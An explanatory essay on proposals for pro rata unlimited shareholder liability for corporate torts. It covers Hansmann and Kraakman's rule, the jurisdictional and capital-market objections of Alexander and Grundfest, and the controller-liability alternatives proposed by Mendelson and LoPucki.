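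Hansmann and Kraakman give a hypothetical example in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, a 1992 reply to one of their critics. Union Carbicide is a chemical company that puts each of its plants in a separate subsidiary. Gas leaks from the plant in Peoria, Illinois, killing 2,000 people and maiming 8,000, and the courts award $10 billion. The Peoria subsidiary has $20 million and its parent has $5 billion. With limited liability at both levels, the victims can collect only the $20 million, or about $2,000 each. If liability passes through to the parent and its shareholders, the parent pays $5 billion and the shareholders owe nearly $5 billion more. A Massachusetts investor with a $100 million portfolio and $50,000 of Union Carbicide stock loses the stock and owes almost $50,000 more.

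Ordinary investment funds would rarely pass liability on to their investors. If a mutual fund with 0.2% of its money in a company had to pay five times the value of its shares, it would owe 1% of its assets. The fund would pay that from its own assets, and a person with $10,000 invested would lose about $100. Hansmann and Kraakman think it would be simplest for diversified pension funds not to pass liability on to their members. They would treat employee share-ownership plans differently, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by placing its shares with its own workers.

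### Whether the shareholders could pay

The pro rata rule depends on shareholders being able to pay what they owe. Hansmann and Kraakman think even a catastrophic judgment is unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times that value. They consider a small investor with a $100,000 portfolio who has 5% of it, or $5,000, in the company. If the excess liability is five times the company's value, she owes $25,000 and also loses her $5,000 in shares, for a total loss of $30,000. Hansmann and Kraakman compare losses of this size to ordinary market fluctuations. That comparison fits a fund that loses 1% better than it fits this investor, who loses 30% of her portfolio.

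They give no data for the figure of five, and the results change quickly with it:

| Excess liability as a multiple of the company's value | Owed by an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company | Owed by a fund with 0.2% of its assets in the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 0.2% of its assets |
| 5 | $25,000 | 1% |
| 20 | $100,000 | 4% |
| 100 | $500,000 | 20% |

A bill of 19 times the company's value would use up the small investor's remaining $95,000, but the fund could survive a multiple of several hundred. Whether the shareholders could pay therefore depends as much on how widely they spread their money as on the size of the disaster.

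Asbestos claims provide a rough check on the assumption. After Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos maker, went bankrupt, the court-approved plan put $1.7 billion, most of the company's value, into a trust for the victims. By 1991 the trust had run out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. That excess was about three and a half times the trust's starting funds, so even the worst American example of the time falls within the assumption. But this is a single case, and the multiple depends on the company's size as well as the harm it does. A listed biotechnology firm worth $200 million that caused a $10 billion accident would reach a multiple of nearly 50.

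The figure of five also depends partly on judges and juries being lenient with individual shareholders, as Hansmann and Kraakman expect when they estimate an upper limit on the likely bill. If courts did reduce awards, shareholders could pay more easily, but the rule would give companies less reason to avoid the largest disasters.

The assumption is weakest for founders, who often have most of their wealth in one company. Suppose a founder owns 30% of a company worth $10 billion and has $500 million of other property. If the excess liability is also $10 billion, she owes $3 billion and can pay at most a sixth of it. Under the pro rata rule, nobody else has to cover the missing $2.5 billion, a quarter of the excess liability.

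### Sending the bills

Even wealthy shareholders may not be worth pursuing if each owes only a little. Although the law professor David Leebron helped make the case for a pro rata rule, he thought collecting from a listed company's shareholders would almost always cost more than it raised, so he expected investors to ignore most of the risk. Simkovic also thinks unlimited liability will inevitably be hard to enforce after the harm has occurred, which is one reason he prefers an annual fee.

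Hansmann and Kraakman reply that Leebron does not explain his claim. Bankruptcy trustees already collect unpaid bills from hundreds or thousands of a failed company's customers. The shareholders' bills should be easier to enforce, because a shareholder could dispute only whether she owned the shares on the liability date. A court could add the cost of collection to the bills of those who disputed this and lost. Insurers might also sell small investors cover for their whole portfolios, in which case the trustee would deal with a few insurers instead of many thousands of households. The smallest debts could go to a collection agency at a discount. As the opening example showed, the company has a reason to be careful even if a court cannot reach every shareholder.

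This reply is more persuasive now than it was then, because institutions own more American shares. In 1990, institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held 45% of all American shares and 48.1% of the shares in the 1,000 largest companies. Their share has grown since, largely because so many people now invest through index funds. A trustee who pursued only the institutions could therefore expect to collect most of what the shareholders of a typical large company owed. These funds can also afford to pay, because they own a little of almost everything. But the management company that votes an index fund's shares on matters such as safety policy doesn't own them. The fund's investors would pay the bill, and the management company would lose only some fees.

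Shareholders are harder to trace than a company's share register suggests. The registered owner of most listed American shares is Cede & Co., a nominee for the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of the shares held by banks and brokers. The banks and brokers in turn hold the shares for their customers. A rule that billed the registered owner would send nearly the whole bill to Cede, which has no stake in the companies. Hansmann and Kraakman noted the problem but left open whether the broker or the customer should owe the money. The customer should owe it, because the customer gains when the share price rises. The trustee would then need each broker's records for the liability date, which a court might choose only years later. Brokers do keep such records, and companies already send dividends and voting papers through the same chain, so this looks like an added expense rather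 than a barrier. Foreign banks that hold shares for foreign customers raise a separate problem, which belongs with the objection that risky shares would move abroad.

### Alexander's critique

Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in 1991 that any state should be able to adopt the rule by itself and apply it to every accident within its borders. Illinois could then make a Massachusetts shareholder of a Delaware company pay for an accident in Illinois, whatever the law in Massachusetts and Delaware. The most detailed legal objection came from the procedure scholar Janet Cooper Alexander, in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992). Hansmann and Kraakman, who replied in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*, summarise her as arguing that a state could not do this without federal legislation and that the attempt would be unconstitutional.

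Part of Alexander's argument concerned personal jurisdiction, a court's power to make a binding order against a particular person. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state court has that power over an outsider only if he has enough contact with the state to make it fair to sue him there. A partner has such contact through the partnership's business because each partner can act for the others, but a passive shareholder in a public company has no comparable control over what the company does in the state. Alexander relied on three Supreme Court decisions. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the Court held that Delaware could not claim jurisdiction over people simply because they owned shares in a Delaware company. In *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984), it said that jurisdiction over a company does not automatically extend to its parent. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), it held that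 a New York car dealer could not be sued in Oklahoma just because a customer had driven his car there and crashed.

She also argued that Illinois could not apply its own law to the question. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal matters, such as how shareholders vote. Alexander included shareholders' liability among these matters. She cited the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of how courts decide which state's law applies, and suggested that the Constitution may require the same result. On this view, the shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware would owe nothing, because Delaware law does not hold them liable.

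Her third, practical point was that in a case with many victims, it would be very complicated to satisfy every judgment against every shareholder. If each of the 10,000 people killed or injured in the Peoria leak had a separate judgment, and Union Carbicide had 100,000 shareholders, there would be a billion separate debts averaging about $5 each. No one would sue for $5, so the claims are worth collecting only if a single court combines them, and a state court can combine only the claims and people within its jurisdiction.

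### Hansmann and Kraakman's reply

On jurisdiction, Hansmann and Kraakman answer that people own shares to profit from the company's business wherever it operates. They read *Shaffer* as a case about property unrelated to the lawsuit, whereas under their rule the shares are the reason the shareholder owes money. They distinguish *World-Wide Volkswagen* because the car dealer had sold the car and no longer had any connection with it, while the shareholders still own the plant that leaked. They accept the holding in *Keeton* and deny that a court with power over a company always has power over its owners.

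They also stress that the shareholder would have little to do. She would not need to travel to Illinois or hire a lawyer there, because the company would defend the case for all its shareholders, and afterwards she could contest only whether she had owned the shares. If the legislature announced the rule well in advance, she would have fair warning and could buy bonds, insurance or shares in a diversified fund instead. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested applying the rule only to claims filed at least two years after its adoption.

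The liability date weakens the argument about representation. By the time of the trial, many of the people who would owe the money may have sold their shares, and the company's new owners may prefer to gamble at the former owners' expense. The reply is that shareholders could object in court that the company has not represented them properly. That protects their rights, but it brings back the individual disputes that the procedure was meant to avoid.

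Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability already exposes shareholders to distant courts. In their example, a widower in Massachusetts has all his savings in an oil company called Flexxon, which does no regular business in Illinois. Flexxon spills oil on the Mississippi, and the Illinois courts award $40 billion against it. The company is worth $30 billion, so the widower loses everything. Hansmann and Kraakman ask why Illinois may ruin him but may not bill a shareholder with $100 million for nearly $50,000. The comparison is strong as an argument about fairness but weaker as a legal one, because Illinois needs no power over the widower to take Flexxon's property. He loses his savings because his shares become worthless, not because a court orders him to pay. Courts give that difference great weight, even if an economist would not.

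Hansmann and Kraakman also argue that every shareholder exercises some control over managers through the share price. Patterson (1995), in *Is Unlimited Liability Really Unattainable*, took this further. It predicted that shareholders who might owe money would investigate companies and demand compensation for the risk of owning dangerous ones. Their influence over corporate behaviour would then become obvious, and judges would become more willing to enforce the liability. But shareholders will investigate only if they already expect judges to enforce the rule.

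The reply on choice of law is stronger. The *Restatement* distinguishes a company's internal matters from acts that affect outsiders, and it lists torts among the latter. Its section on shareholder liability refers to the company's "creditors for corporate debts", which need not include accident victims. According to its notes, a state may hold the shareholders of an outside company liable for something the company did in the state, if the state's relationship with the shareholders makes that reasonable. The notes cite two Supreme Court cases, *Pinney v. Nelson* (1901) and *Thomas v. Matthiessen* (1914), in which the Court allowed California to apply its own shareholder liability to companies chartered in states that limited it. The charter in *Thomas* explicitly ruled out shareholder liability. Alexander replied that these shareholders had in effect accepted California law by planning to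 do business there. Hansmann and Kraakman think this supports their argument, since the Court's reasoning would cover any company that plans to do business in a state.

They add that Delaware can't be allowed to decide the question for other states, because it collects fees from companies and its own residents rarely suffer the harm. If the law of the state of incorporation governed, Delaware could cap every company's tort liability at $5,000 and attract still more companies. Nobody would expect Illinois to respect such a cap. This is a good reason for Illinois courts to apply Illinois law, but they must also have jurisdiction over the shareholder. The old California cases help less with jurisdiction, because they concerned which law applied and both predate the modern minimum contacts test, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1945.

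Hansmann and Kraakman concede that Alexander was probably right about the complexity of cases with many victims. But they argue that such cases would be rare, that most claims would be against a parent company or a few owners, and that victims would have strong reasons to combine their lawsuits.

### Jurisdiction since 1992

More recent decisions are mixed. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company can normally be sued on any subject only in the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters. A lawsuit elsewhere must be connected with what the company did there. This makes it harder to argue that a large fund or parent company can be sued in Illinois simply because it does a lot of business there.

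*Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) reopened another way for states to gain jurisdiction over outside companies. Robert Mallory, a former mechanic for the Virginia-based railway, sued it in Pennsylvania over illness that he blamed on his work in Ohio and Virginia. Under Pennsylvania law, an outside company that registers to do business in the state consents to lawsuits there on any subject. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this does not violate the company's right to due process. Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, thought that such a law might still be unconstitutional because it burdens trade between states.

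If Illinois had a law like Pennsylvania's, its courts could have jurisdiction over any parent company or other corporate shareholder registered there, without any argument about minimum contacts. That would reach many of the shareholders who owe the most, but not the Massachusetts investor, who has never registered anywhere. Illinois might try to treat buying shares in a company that does business there as consent, but a person who buys shares through a broker has signed nothing and may not know where the company operates. *Mallory* offers little support for that approach because it concerned a company that had itself filed the registration papers.

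State courts remain reluctant to treat share ownership as enough for jurisdiction over the owner. In a case reported by FindLaw, the Nevada Supreme Court held that Cede's passive legal title to shares in a Nevada company did not create the necessary contact with the state. The court cited an earlier decision that a subsidiary's business in Nevada does not establish jurisdiction over a parent that exercises only the control a sole shareholder ordinarily would. Neither ruling involved a law that made owners pay, but they show that a court would have to depart considerably from precedent to reach even a parent company on the basis of ownership.

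Delaware has had trouble reaching investors with much more influence than that. A subsidiary of Porsche invested in a startup called Zync in return for a board seat and a veto over certain decisions. According to an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, Zync later tried to bring a nonresident before the court on the basis of a failure to act. *Investor Who Controlled Blockholder Director Not Subject to Delaware Jurisdiction* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, reports that the attempt failed. The court observed that vetoes of this kind are spreading and that Delaware has no statute for bringing the investors who hold them to court. Delaware could pass one, as it has for company directors. But when one of its judges invited a debate about doing so for controlling shareholders, *Should Delaware Have Statutory Personal Jurisdiction Over Non-Resident*, a commentary from the European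 Corporate Governance Institute, argued that it would go too far, because abuse by some controllers does not justify claiming jurisdiction over all of them in advance. A statute covering people who own a hundred shares would be even more contentious.

### A federal statute

Alexander thought the rule was possible and described federal legislation for it, which she believed would be constitutional and would fit well with other reforms to mass accident litigation. Hansmann and Kraakman agree that federal legislation is the better course, and say they discussed state law only to show that a state need not wait for Congress.

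A federal statute would remove most of the obstacles. Federal law overrides state law, so Delaware's rules for its companies would no longer matter. One federal court could hear all the victims' claims and issue a single bill to each shareholder, so a billion debts of $5 would become 100,000 debts averaging about $50,000. Congress can also authorise federal courts to summon defendants from anywhere in the country, so a shareholder's contacts with Illinois would matter much less.

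The Supreme Court's decision in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) strengthens this last point. It upheld a federal statute that exposed Palestinian organisations to lawsuits in American courts over terrorist attacks abroad. Florey (2026) reads the decision as tying the Fourteenth Amendment's limits on state courts to the territorial reach of each state's power, while the Fifth Amendment's limits on the federal government appear to be more modest. If that reading is right, the federal route's advantage over the state route has grown since Alexander wrote. But Congress has never passed such a statute for the pro rata rule, and no state can try this version, the most workable one, by itself. Even with a federal statute, collecting from a shareholder who lives abroad would depend on a foreign court's willingness to enforce it.

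## The objection that capital markets would move risky shares out of reach

A shareholder whose home courts refuse to enforce American judgments can ignore a bill for excess liability. Shares in a dangerous company are therefore worth more to him than to an investor whose assets American courts can seize. In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest argued that investors would trade on this difference until the pro rata rule had almost no effect. He accepted for the sake of argument that the rule was good policy. Hansmann and Kraakman replied in the same issue of the *Yale Law Journal* with *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992).

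The dispute is about which shareholders are assessable, meaning that a court can in practice collect from them. A shareholder may be nonassessable because he lives beyond the court's reach, owes too little to be worth pursuing, or has nothing to take. As Hansmann and Kraakman restate the argument, nonassessable investors would buy shares in companies likely to owe large damages, and assessable investors would keep to safe companies. Both groups would then hold lopsided portfolios, so they would trade with each other until they had roughly the risks and returns they started with.

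### An example with two investors

Suppose a chemical company will be worth $100 million in a year if nothing goes wrong, but has a 5% chance of an accident that does $300 million of harm. The accident would use up the company's $100 million and leave $200 million unpaid. A software company is certain to be worth $95 million. Under limited liability, an investor who cares only about average outcomes values each company at $95 million. An American investor and an offshore investor each own half of each company.

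Now a legislature adopts the pro rata rule. The American's half of the chemical company carries a 5% chance of a $100 million bill, which costs her $5 million on average, so her half is worth $42.5 million to her instead of $47.5 million. It is still worth $47.5 million to the offshore investor, who will never pay the bill. He therefore trades his half of the software company for her half of the chemical company. They also sign a contract under which, in a year, she will pay him half of what the software company is worth and he will pay her half of what the chemical company's shares are worth.

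| | Wealth if no accident | Wealth after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| American, limited liability | $97.5 million | $47.5 million |
| American, pro rata rule without trades | $97.5 million | minus $52.5 million |
| American, pro rata rule after the trades | $97.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Offshore investor, in every case | $97.5 million | $47.5 million |

After the trades, both investors are in the same position as under limited liability. The victims still collect $100 million of their $300 million. The market still values the chemical company at $95 million, so managers who watch the share price have no new reason to prevent the accident. A court might seize the $47.5 million that the American owes under the contract, but the offshore investor could probably avoid this by dealing through a foreign bank.

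Hansmann and Kraakman think the objection depends on how many shares nonassessable investors can hold. If there are enough of these investors to own nearly all the dangerous companies, unlimited liability fails even if they never trade with anyone else. Oil, chemical, drug and tobacco companies have little in common apart from the risk of lawsuits, so a portfolio of only these companies would be fairly diversified. If there are too few of these investors, the trading is useful because it spreads the risk of accidents more widely.

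Suppose offshore investors can afford only 40% of the chemical company. Americans must own the other 60%, and they will buy only if the company is valued at $85 million. Shares are identical, so they all sell at about that valuation, and the offshore investors get a bargain. The price reflects the whole $10 million of average unpaid harm, although a court could collect at most $120 million of the $200 million. Managers can therefore face nearly the full incentive while a large minority of shareholders escape liability. If offshore investors can afford the entire company, the price stays at $95 million and the incentive disappears.

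Ordinary trading in shares would probably survive the rule. *Limited liability and shares' pricing* uses the capital asset pricing model, which values a share by how closely its returns follow the whole market's. It concludes that pro rata liability keeps the features of limited liability that matter for the pricing and liquidity of shares. It suggests that the remaining advantage of limited liability may be that it is cheaper and easier to apply in bankruptcy.

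### Securities that pay like shares

Grundfest expected companies to make evasion easier by issuing as few shares as possible. A company could raise most of its money through equity substitutes, which pay much like shares but are not legally shares. Examples include convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for a set number of shares, and warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. Their holders profit when the company does well but would not be on the list of shareholders after an accident.

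Replacing shares with substitutes does not in itself reduce what victims can collect. If the same index funds own every share before and after a company replaces 90% of its equity with convertible bonds, each fund owes what it owed before. Victims collect less only if the remaining shares go to people who can't pay or whom a court can't reach, which is easier to arrange when there are few shares to sell.

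In that case Hansmann and Kraakman would have courts treat the substitutes as shares. Suppose an offshore owner holds a company's last 10 million shares, and American investors hold bonds that convert into 90 million more. After an accident that leaves $5 billion unpaid, the bondholders would owe 90% of it, or $4.5 billion. Courts might sometimes have to treat ordinary debt as shares too. If directors or officers own no shares but have lent the company a lot of money and rank behind its other lenders, a court could count those loans as equity at face value.

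Grundfest replied that it would be "trivially easy" for a company to find an innocent reason for issuing substitutes, such as that they cost less than shares. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that a company would have to change so much that a court could hardly miss it. The market in its shares, on which convertible bonds depend for their value, would disappear, and control would have to pass to the people who now bore the risk. A lower cost of capital would be a weak justification if the saving came at the expense of accident victims.

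They also point to the corporate income tax. American companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends, so they save tax on every dollar of shares they replace with debt. Yet they continue to issue shares and pay the tax. Under unlimited liability, replacing shares with debt would save nothing on accident claims until the remaining owners were out of claimants' reach.

This reply is convincing for a company that has nearly abolished its shares, but less so for one whose founders own most of the ordinary shares and whose outside investors hold convertible securities for normal business reasons. Those investors owe nothing if courts wait for proof of evasion, but treating every convertible security as a share would make an ordinary way of raising money riskier.

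### Funds that hold one company's shares

Investment banks could offer a similar escape from liability. A bank would set up a fund that owns only shares in one dangerous company. The fund would issue no shares of its own, and would raise money by selling bonds and warrants to wealthy Americans. An accident would bankrupt the fund, and it would have no shareholders to hold liable.

Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that any court would accept a fund whose only purpose was to avoid liability. A judge could divide the damages among investors in proportion to what each had invested, so someone who supplied $20 million of a $100 million fund would owe a fifth. Because investors would expect this, the bank would struggle to sell the fund. Hansmann and Kraakman also note that courts had little difficulty with similar schemes in the period before the 1930s when shareholders of a failed American bank could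 owe money beyond what they had invested.

By the same reasoning, a court could hold the American in the two-investor example liable, because a shareholder of the chemical company sold her a claim on half its value. Hansmann and Kraakman would exempt only options, futures and similar contracts issued by people who own none of the company's shares. Putting a foreign bank between the two investors might therefore protect her.

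It is uncertain whether judges would look past legal form in this way. Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, argued that companies rarely get outsiders to help them put assets beyond the reach of future victims, because such deals bring taxes, bad publicity and the risk of personal or criminal liability. He thinks existing law can deal with schemes among insiders after they happen.

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* is less encouraging. Under CERCLA, a 1980 federal law on toxic waste, the "operator" of a polluted site must pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether this covered a parent company that controlled the subsidiary running the site. The Supreme Court called limited liability a "bedrock principle" and held that the parent counted as an operator only if it had itself managed the site's pollution or its compliance with environmental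 law. Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, takes this as strong evidence that statutes of this kind will do little to widen shareholders' liability. A statute creating the pro rata rule would name shareholders explicitly, so judges could not restore limited liability so easily. But the rule would also need judges to treat bondholders and fund investors as shareholders when the statute did not call them shareholders, and *Bestfoods* suggests that judges might refuse.

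### Small shareholders

Grundfest argued that small American shareholders would form another group of owners who in practice escaped liability, because collecting from them might cost more than it raised. He based his estimate of the costs on Alexander, who had assumed that victims would sue under state law.

Hansmann and Kraakman again rely on a federal statute, which could add the cost of collection to the debt of anyone who refused to pay. If a shareholder owes $400 and collecting it costs $600, she can safely ignore the bill today. Under the statute she would owe $1,000, and a debt collector would have reason to pursue her. Congress could do this without help from foreign governments, and it would probably work against most solvent Americans.

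Small investors can also hold only a limited amount of risky shares. If each held $2,000 of shares in a company, it would take 25 million of them to own one worth $50 billion, but only 100,000 to own one worth $200 million. The objection is therefore more plausible for small listed companies.

### Shareholders abroad

Hansmann and Kraakman call offshore investors the most difficult challenge to their rule, because no change in American law can make a foreign court collect a debt. They suggest restricting how much of a dangerous company such investors may own. A regulator would identify risky industries, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and at least 60% of the shareholders of each company in them would have to be reachable. Three groups would qualify:

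- American residents
- institutions with substantial or well-diversified assets in the United States
- investors from countries that have agreed by treaty to let American courts bill them

A company could avoid the 60% floor by buying enough liability insurance. The regulator would set the required amount at a large multiple of the company's capital or annual spending, so that almost every company would prefer to keep enough reachable shareholders.

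If the chemical company were exactly at the floor, its reachable shareholders would owe $120 million of the missing $200 million. Hansmann and Kraakman also mention a stricter version for companies with, say, 20% to 40% foreign ownership, in which the reachable shareholders would owe the whole shortfall. A reachable shareholder with 1% of the company would then owe $3.3 million instead of $2 million, and the company would have a reason to pay Americans larger dividends than foreigners in compensation.

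The paper concedes that its 60% figure is arbitrary and that 50% or 80% might be better. The choice may not matter much for managers' incentives, because Americans will demand a lower share price to compensate for the risk whenever the company needs them as shareholders. It matters more to victims, who can collect only from shareholders within legal reach.

Grundfest objected that foreigners could get around the floor by setting up an American investment company to hold the risky shares. Hansmann and Kraakman concede this and would look through the investment company to its owners, unless it had substantial or diversified assets of its own. Grundfest also objected that the floor might break treaties in which the United States promises to treat foreign companies no less favourably than its own. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the floor only takes away an advantage that American-owned companies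 don't have. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but a foreign government need not accept it, and no tribunal has ruled on such a floor. The United States would also have to negotiate treaties that let its courts bill foreign shareholders, and a country that profits from sheltering investors has little reason to sign one.

Companies would struggle to comply too, because a listed company doesn't choose its shareholders. If foreigners bought shares until reachable shareholders owned only 59%, the company would need insurance that insurers might refuse to sell. To prevent this, it would need the power to refuse buyers or force sales, and reliable records of who owns the shares each broker holds. Hansmann and Kraakman expect the reporting and monitoring costs to be modest, but give no estimate. Billing foreign governments' investment funds, some of which own stakes in AI developers,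 could be even harder.

Grundfest doubted more generally that regulators could keep up with financial markets. In one of his examples, Japanese insurers had to make certain payments out of current income and got around the rule by buying shares for their dividends. Hansmann and Kraakman respond that the regulator could have counted only dividends on shares held for at least six months. The example is weak evidence against a floor on ownership, but it suggests that a regulator would have to keep revising its rules.

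The floor would also do nothing about foreign companies with foreign shareholders that do dangerous work in the United States. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman suggested banning such companies from certain kinds of business, or requiring them to post a bond or buy heavy insurance. Production could also move abroad, and Grundfest hinted that the higher cost of American goods might be as serious an obstacle as the capital markets. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that if tort liability costs American manufacturers too much, Congress should reform tort law directly. If another country subsidises its exports by letting factories harm their workers or pollute its land, they think the United States should accept that choice instead of copying it. This makes sense for local pollution, but not for an accident abroad that could injure people in the United States.

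### Selling the company to someone with little to lose

Domestic shareholders can be nonassessable too, because a person who has put all her money into one company has nothing left to pay with when it fails. Hansmann and Kraakman worried about such owners in 1991 and called them high rollers. A high roller could borrow most of the price of a chemical plant using the plant as collateral, keep the profits in good years, and declare bankruptcy after an accident. The plant might be no safer than before, and the new owner might run it worse.

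Something similar was already happening in 1990, when oil companies faced laws that put no limit on liability for spills. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, at least one international oil company was leaving the title to its oil in transit with a company controlled by Marc Rich, a fugitive trader in Switzerland. A Texan trader offered to take over the risk for refiners for at least 20 cents a barrel, and planned to sell his American property and move his family to Switzerland. At 20 cents a barrel, his fee on a cargo of 500,000 barrels would be $100,000. A refiner facing a one in 10,000 chance of a $2 billion bill would save $100,000 on average by hiring him.

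Hansmann and Kraakman expected few people to be suitable high rollers. A high roller must be rich enough to persuade lenders to finance a chemical plant, but not rich enough to pay for a disaster. She must also be willing to risk bankruptcy, able to run the business or choose people who can, and comfortable with a plan designed to leave victims unpaid. Specialised equipment is poor collateral, so lenders would want her to supply much of the money herself. This is plausible for a chemical plant, but they give no figure for how many such people exist.

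Owners could also keep their companies and shield their other property, for instance by putting it in a trust for their children or saving more in pension funds, which American courts protect from tort judgments. A shareholder with 1% of her wealth in a listed company would have little reason to do this. The owner of a small firm has a stronger motive, but she often has to guarantee the firm's loans personally, and her bank won't accept a guarantee from someone who has put all her other property out of creditors' reach.

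### Breaking up an industry

A large company could split its dangerous work among outside owners. An oil company might sell each of its tankers to a different person and then hire the new owners to carry its oil. A drug company might leave early testing to small firms and buy only the drugs that proved safe.

An oil company could gain a lot by selling its tankers to individuals who own little else. Suppose a tanker is worth $50 million and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a spill that does $2 billion of harm. A company that could pay for the spill would expect to lose $2 million a year. An individual who owned only the ship would expect to lose $50,000. The sale would be profitable unless separate ownership added more than $1.95 million a year to the cost of running the ship. With a fleet of 100 tankers, the company and the buyers could share up to $195 million a year at the victims'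 expense.

Hansmann and Kraakman expected such sales to be worthwhile only in a narrow range of cases, because 100 separate owners may run tankers less efficiently than one company. But the saving in liability grows with the size of the possible disaster, while the inefficiency doesn't, so selling is most tempting for the activities that could do the most harm, provided that small owners can run them at all.

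They also pointed out that the sales would be conspicuous, and that a legislature could make them unprofitable. It could remove the whole saving by making the owners of the oil jointly liable for spills, or reduce it by requiring insurance. If each tanker had to carry $1 billion of cover at a fair price of $1 million a year, the saving would fall from $1.95 million to $950,000. Insurance that covered only part of the harm would be enough if it reduced the saving below the cost of running the ships separately.

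The history of American hazardous waste disposal gives some support to this combination. In the 1970s, many small firms with little capital did the work. A 1976 law required them to have minimum assets or insurance and to use more expensive technology. CERCLA then extended liability to owners and operators, and before *Bestfoods* some courts applied it to parents, lenders and customers too. The industry consolidated into fewer, larger and better-funded firms. Since several rules changed at about the same time, this history doesn't show what shareholder liability would do by itself.

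Companies can already avoid liability without selling anything, by putting each tanker in its own subsidiary. Any new evasion under the pro rata rule should therefore be weighed against the evasion it would end. Hansmann and Kraakman thought evasion might become rarer under their rule but more wasteful where it occurred. LoPucki writes that even the largest businesses increasingly run dangerous operations through subsidiaries with too little capital. If he is right, the rule could end a lot of existing evasion.

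### Liability for shareholders who can control the company

Grundfest's objection relies on passive shareholders, who can sell to someone offshore and give up only their shares. A controlling owner would also have to give up control of the company. Mendelson therefore proposed making only shareholders whose holdings gave them the capacity to control the company liable. They would owe the whole excess liability, jointly and severally if there were more than one. All other shareholders would keep limited liability.

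Mendelson argues that controlling shareholders are the most dangerous kind, because they can push cautious managers into taking more risk and can often get more out of the company than their share of the profits. Suppose an investor owns 40% of a company and controls it. A project would earn the company $50 million and another of the investor's businesses $20 million, but would cause an average of $80 million in excess liability, a net loss to society of $10 million. Under the pro rata rule, the investor would receive $20 million from each business and owe $32 million, so she would gain $8 million and go ahead. Under Mendelson's rule, the investor would owe the whole $80 million and would stop the project.

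The same rule can stop a project that would benefit society. If a project would earn the company $50 million, bring the investor nothing extra and cause $30 million in excess liability, society would gain $20 million. The investor would receive $20 million of the earnings but owe the full $30 million, so she would refuse. Insurance would solve this, because the company would pay the $30 million premium and all its shareholders would share the cost. Mendelson accepts that her rule could discourage useful activities that can't be insured. This is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks, because insurers are least willing to cover the largest losses.

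Courts would have to decide which shareholders have the capacity to control a company. A majority shareholder clearly does. For smaller holdings, Mendelson would have courts decide case by case. She notes that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, presumes control when someone has more than 25% of the votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has referred to a common belief that 20% is usually enough in a widely held company. A pension fund with 8% would not become liable merely because its votes once decided the election of a director. An investor with 51% would be liable even if she never interfered.

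Dow Corning, a maker of silicone breast implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of it, and everyone on its board was a current or former officer or director of one of them. Dow Chemical had also done Dow Corning's research on the hazards of silicone for decades. Courts still refused to pierce the corporate veil, although both parents later contributed to a settlement in return for protection from further lawsuits. Under Mendelson's rule, both would have been liable for whatever Dow Corning could not pay. Critics of the implant verdicts thought the scientific evidence was weak, a complaint Mendelson would address by improving tort law.

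### LoPucki's worldwide version

LoPucki's proposed controller liability would apply to people who actually control a company, whether or not they own shares in it. This would close some of the gaps that equity substitutes open. An investor who ran a company through loans and contracts would be liable without a court having to treat the loans as shares. Liability would fall on whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act. If a company carelessly buried toxic waste in 1990 and the waste leaked in 2010, whoever controlled the company in 1990 would pay, even if he had sold it long before the leak. Because selling after the act would not avoid liability, the rule would need no liability date based on what managers knew. A claimant could usually settle the matter in one lawsuit.

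LoPucki answers the offshore problem by requiring anyone in the world who controlled a company doing business in the United States to consent to the jurisdiction of American courts, which would decide the claims. A controller who used foreign law to avoid paying could no longer do business in the United States, and the government would impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that protected him.

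The ban needs no foreign court to enforce it, which makes it stronger than the 60% floor, but it works only on people with enough American business to lose. A foreign controller who owes $5 billion will pay if his American businesses are worth $8 billion to him. If they are worth $3 billion, he will abandon them, and the victims will get only what a court can seize. The ban would have even less effect on a high roller with one company and no other plans. Diplomatic sanctions would require a president to damage relations with another country, perhaps an ally, over unpaid damages, and it is untested whether any government would do that.

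If liability depends on actual control, a shareholder who owns 30% and leaves the managers alone might owe nothing, even though he could replace them. Investors might then pay less attention to safety, for fear that a court would treat their oversight as control. Mendelson's test removes this way of avoiding liability, and with it that reason to neglect safety, but it encourages investors to sell until they own less than whatever percentage courts treat as control. A dangerous company could then lose the only shareholder with a large enough stake to supervise it.

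Neither version would make shareholders liable if nobody controls the company. If the largest shareholder of a listed company owns 7%, victims could recover no more than under limited liability. Such companies are few, but they include many of the largest businesses. The New York Stock Exchange listed fewer than 3,000 companies around 2000, less than 0.1% of the corporations that filed American tax returns. Even if a court treated a dominant chief executive as the controller, his wealth would cover little of the damages from a $10 billion disaster.

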